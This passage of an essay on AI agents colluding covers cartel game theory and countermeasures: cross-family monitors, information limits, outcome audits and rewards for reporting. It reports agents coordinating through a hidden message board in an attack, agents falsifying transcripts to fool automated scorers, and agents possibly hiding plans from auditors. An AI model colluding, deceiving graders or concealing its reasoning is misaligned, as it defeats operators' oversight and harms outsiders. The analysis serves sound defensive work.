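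Anderson recommends choosing a monitor from a different model family than the working agents, because the conditions that lead one copy of a model to misbehave may affect other copies in the same way. The working agents can still share habits that help them coordinate.

### Limiting what agents can see

A cartel can punish undercutting only if its members notice it. Suppose sellers A and B keep prices high with grim triggers, and each round has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. A seller that secretly undercuts gains 1 per round until the other notices, then loses 1 in every later round. Undercutting is unprofitable if the other seller reacts after three rounds, but profitable if it reacts after four.

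Delaying information can break up a cartel in theory, but a seller whose sales suddenly drop can often guess why. Buyers also need to see current prices, and Anthropic's agents needed only a public board to match prices. Closing private channels is still worthwhile where agents have no legitimate reason to use them, because it makes explicit agreements harder.

As a general policy, however, limiting information is the countermeasure most likely to suppress desirable cooperation. The four-round delay that breaks up the cartel would also break an agreement to protect a fishery. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum might stop the flood of requests in its job-queue experiment. Operators could provide a forum they can read, though agents may still leave messages elsewhere.

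### Audits of outcomes

An auditor can look for harm to outsiders instead of restricting how agents communicate. In principle, this is the most selective approach, because a test for inflated prices should not flag agents that share a server efficiently. But high prices can have innocent causes, such as rising costs, and agents can collude without leaving evidence of an agreement. Economist Mallesh Pai says in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) that regulators find it very hard to object to prices that merely "feel wrong" when there is no threat or agreement to point to.

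Audits can also come too late. On June 27, two weeks before the main attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious network activity to an improvised message board but let the test continue. The people in charge of incident response did not realize how important the messages were.

Colluding agents may also tamper with the evidence. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, while OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators, and did not alter their private reasoning, so it was useful evidence in this case. An agent that expected an auditor to read its reasoning might hide its plans there too.

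### Rewards for reporting

Some competition authorities offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses, and a similar reward could make AI agents less willing to trust their partners in collusion. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, a seller can expect 10 in total from continued collusion and 5 from competition. A reward above 5 would therefore make reporting more profitable than continuing to collude. A seller that expects its partner to report also expects the cartel to end, so even a small reward or an exemption from a fine would give it a reason to report first.

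The reward works only if agents care about it. Recruiters in the Hugging Face incident persuaded some agents to put their own tasks at risk for the group, so a modest reward might not have persuaded those agents to turn against the group. If one copy of a model has a reason to stay silent, the other copies may stay silent for the same reason. A large reward gives agents a motive to accuse honest partners, or to start a cartel so they can expose it.

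An operator can discourage false accusations by paying only for reports it can confirm and paying nothing to the agent that started the scheme. Ordinary teamwork should then be safe as long as the operator has defined which harms count as collusion. If the definition is vague, agents may avoid useful agreements because a partner might report them.
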